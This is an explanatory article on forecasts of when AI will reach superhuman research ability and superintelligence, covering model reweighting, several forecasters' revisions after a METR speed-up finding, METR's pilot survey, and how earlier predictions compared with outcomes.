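The DeepMind researchers suggest running several forecasting models side by side and changing their weights as data arrive. The arithmetic is the same as for hypotheses. Each model forecasts a number, and the models that gave the observed value a higher probability gain weight. The table shows an illustrative example, using the gain in points on a capability index over a year and assuming that each model's errors follow a bell curve.

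| Model | Forecast gain | Weight before | Weight after a gain of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 15, give or take 6 | 50% | 28% |
| Feedback limited by compute | 20, give or take 6 | 30% | 48% |
| Strong feedback | 30, give or take 10 | 20% | 24% |

The observed gain is equally far from the strong-feedback and compute-limited forecasts, but the strong-feedback model gains much less weight than the compute-limited model because it spread its probability over a wider range. Vague models shouldn't get full credit for being compatible with any result.

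Lifland and colleagues did something similar within a single model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by as much as METR's figures implied. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, because that meant the pace of progress had been growing less steeply.

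The February 2027 date deserves caution because the model had given this speed-up a very low probability. The remaining futures therefore come from the extremes of a model that had just made a bad prediction, and they may have reached 1.7x for reasons unrelated to what happened at Anthropic. The group looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion. A fuller reweighting would allow for METR being wrong, since a total speed-up of 1.3x, which would not surprise METR either, would have been much less improbable under the model. It would also keep some weight on the possibility that none of the models is any good.

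### Who moved in November 2026

The podcaster Patel made one of the largest revisions. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. He cites METR's finding and the two companies' figures on their own use of AI, but AI's rapid progress in mathematics seems to have persuaded him most. Replying to objections, he argues that automated research could produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

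Cotra calls METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, bigger than the attack on Hugging Face. She estimates a tenfold labour uplift at Anthropic, and so thinks the assessment, taken at face value, points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. She had not seen the unredacted version.

Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows development, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reasoning that automating AI development rapidly increases the quality and quantity of the labour that goes into it. The probability should fall as the year passes without superintelligence. If the one-in-three chance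 were spread evenly over the year, six months without superintelligence would leave a 20% chance for the other six.

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts, in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would help research before that point. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's researchers, then moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasts barely changed in August.

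The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed the evidence the group relies on. They had found time horizons a weak guide, because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They added revenue and, as their preferred measure, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. So when METR's finding implied a large uplift in November, it concerned the indicator they had just decided to trust most. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

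Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote its report on ASI, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). Like Hassabis's forecast, his is about when the transition starts, not how long it takes.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years, in which AI improves itself enormously on a fixed stock of chips. The episode's summary puts his chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and his median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, his opponent, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. Both agreed that the gap isn't huge, and a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would be enough to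 raise a 20% chance to 50%.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give no date. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast society is transformed more than AI's capabilities do. They have founded a research organisation to gather evidence on recursive self-improvement, how quickly AI spreads, and the bottlenecks between capability and its effects. Their thesis is mostly about what happens after a capability exists, so they could be right about society even if ASI followed AGI within a year.

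The last column of the table is an inference from each position, not something the forecasters have committed themselves to.

| Forecaster | Evidence that matters most | Reading that should change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI's results on checkable problems | AI's training tricks keep failing on full-sized models |
| Cotra | Pace of progress at Anthropic | Pace holds at 2x or falls during 2027 |
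| Christiano | Automation of AI research | Agents still need people for most long research tasks in mid-2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Speed-up of research due to AI | The 1.7x estimate shrinks when METR measures again |
| Legg | Breadth of ordinary cognitive ability | New models still fail at everyday tasks most people can do |
| Erdil | Whether fixed computing power is enough | Research keeps accelerating with little growth in compute |
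| Kapoor and colleagues | Speed of organisational change | Institutions reorganise around new models within months |

Video games may provide an early test. One of Patel's measures of general ability is how quickly an AI masters a game it has never seen. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the main online store for computer games, by next year. If that happens, Patel should see it as a sign of progress, but it should barely change Erdil's forecast, which already allows for it and still puts full automation at about 2040. If it doesn't happen, both should expect slower progress.

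The two sides may interpret revenue differently. Patel told Christiano that revenue growth is slowing even though METR finds that progress has doubled. Kapoor and colleagues would expect this gap between capability and effects. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can answer that revenue depends on customers and the supply of chips, and that it may stop tracking research before an explosion starts. The slowdown is therefore better evidence about the pace of adoption than about the length of the transition.

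### METR's pilot study

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tested in advance which indicator readings would change people's forecasts. They surveyed eight people they called experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general questions. The main question was whether effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would mean progress three times as fast. METR defined effective compute as how much more computing the older methods would have needed to match the newer model, given about three months to adapt those methods.

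Participants also gave conditional forecasts, such as the probability of the threefold acceleration if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects.

| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats humans on month-long research | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme societal events | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

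The month-long projects closed most of the gap between superforecasters and experts on acceleration. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while the experts' median hardly changed. Comparing medians is a rough method, since the median forecaster may differ from one question to the next. Neither group thought that beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day, would be very informative, because many participants already expected AI to do so by 2027.

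The experts and superforecasters agreed about acceleration but not about its consequences. Even when METR asked them to assume a tenfold acceleration, they remained far apart on extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts mostly thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI. The superforecasters were split on that, and doubted that even AGI would cause such extreme events, because of physical barriers and human intervention.

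The medians are only suggestive, because there were just 18 participants, some of their answers differed by orders of magnitude, and METR noted that the experts were not a representative sample. But the question was precise enough to compare with later data. Two years at 1.9 times the old pace would produce 3.8 years' worth of progress, well short of the six needed to meet the threshold. The last period that could count covers 2027 and 2028, so progress would have to reach three times the old pace almost immediately. The comparison is inexact because METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, after the six-year reference period. If progress was already faster by then, the threshold is closer than these figures suggest.

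### How earlier forecasts turned out

Over the past 18 months, people have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so somewhat less. Heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. According to Todd, it would have worked quite well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18.

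| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% at end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | 23% at end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, 80% time horizon | 3 hours at end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
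| AI researchers, AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd identifies two mistakes behind the misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one, and then the faster progress continued. That was a reasonable bet, similar to the 25% probability that the worked example leaves on steady growth after one reading. The second mistake was to underrate small gains at low scores. Benchmarks at that stage tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that has barely moved may be about to rise a lot.

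The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, was too fast on most counts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that its quantitative predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, and they later raised the estimate to around 75%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but company valuations were behind. Scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%.

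In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives within a year of the full automation of coding. At 65% of the pace, the same transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Lifland's own median for its length was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about one.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the AI 2027 scenario was Kokotajlo's most likely story, but the rest of the team expected slower progress, so it might be faster than about 80% of possible futures. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace therefore doesn't mean the team's median forecast failed. The grade also depends on the indicator. In February, AI was speeding up research less than the scenario predicted, but by November, if METR's figures are right, the speed-up was five months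 ahead of schedule.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world have erred the other way, by predicting change too early. The misses in the AI Forecast Ledger include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. The record so far supports expecting capabilities to arrive sooner than forecasters' median dates, and the effects of those capabilities to arrive later than headline predictions. It provides little evidence about the time from AGI to ASI, because no forecast of that interval can be checked yet.

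Some forecasts may never get a clear score. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reviews the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report graded its ten predictions from the previous year as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, and counted a prediction with several conditions as fulfilled only if every condition was met. One of its new predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. In a survey published in June, LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Both forecasts could turn out to be right, depending on what "AGI" means in the first.
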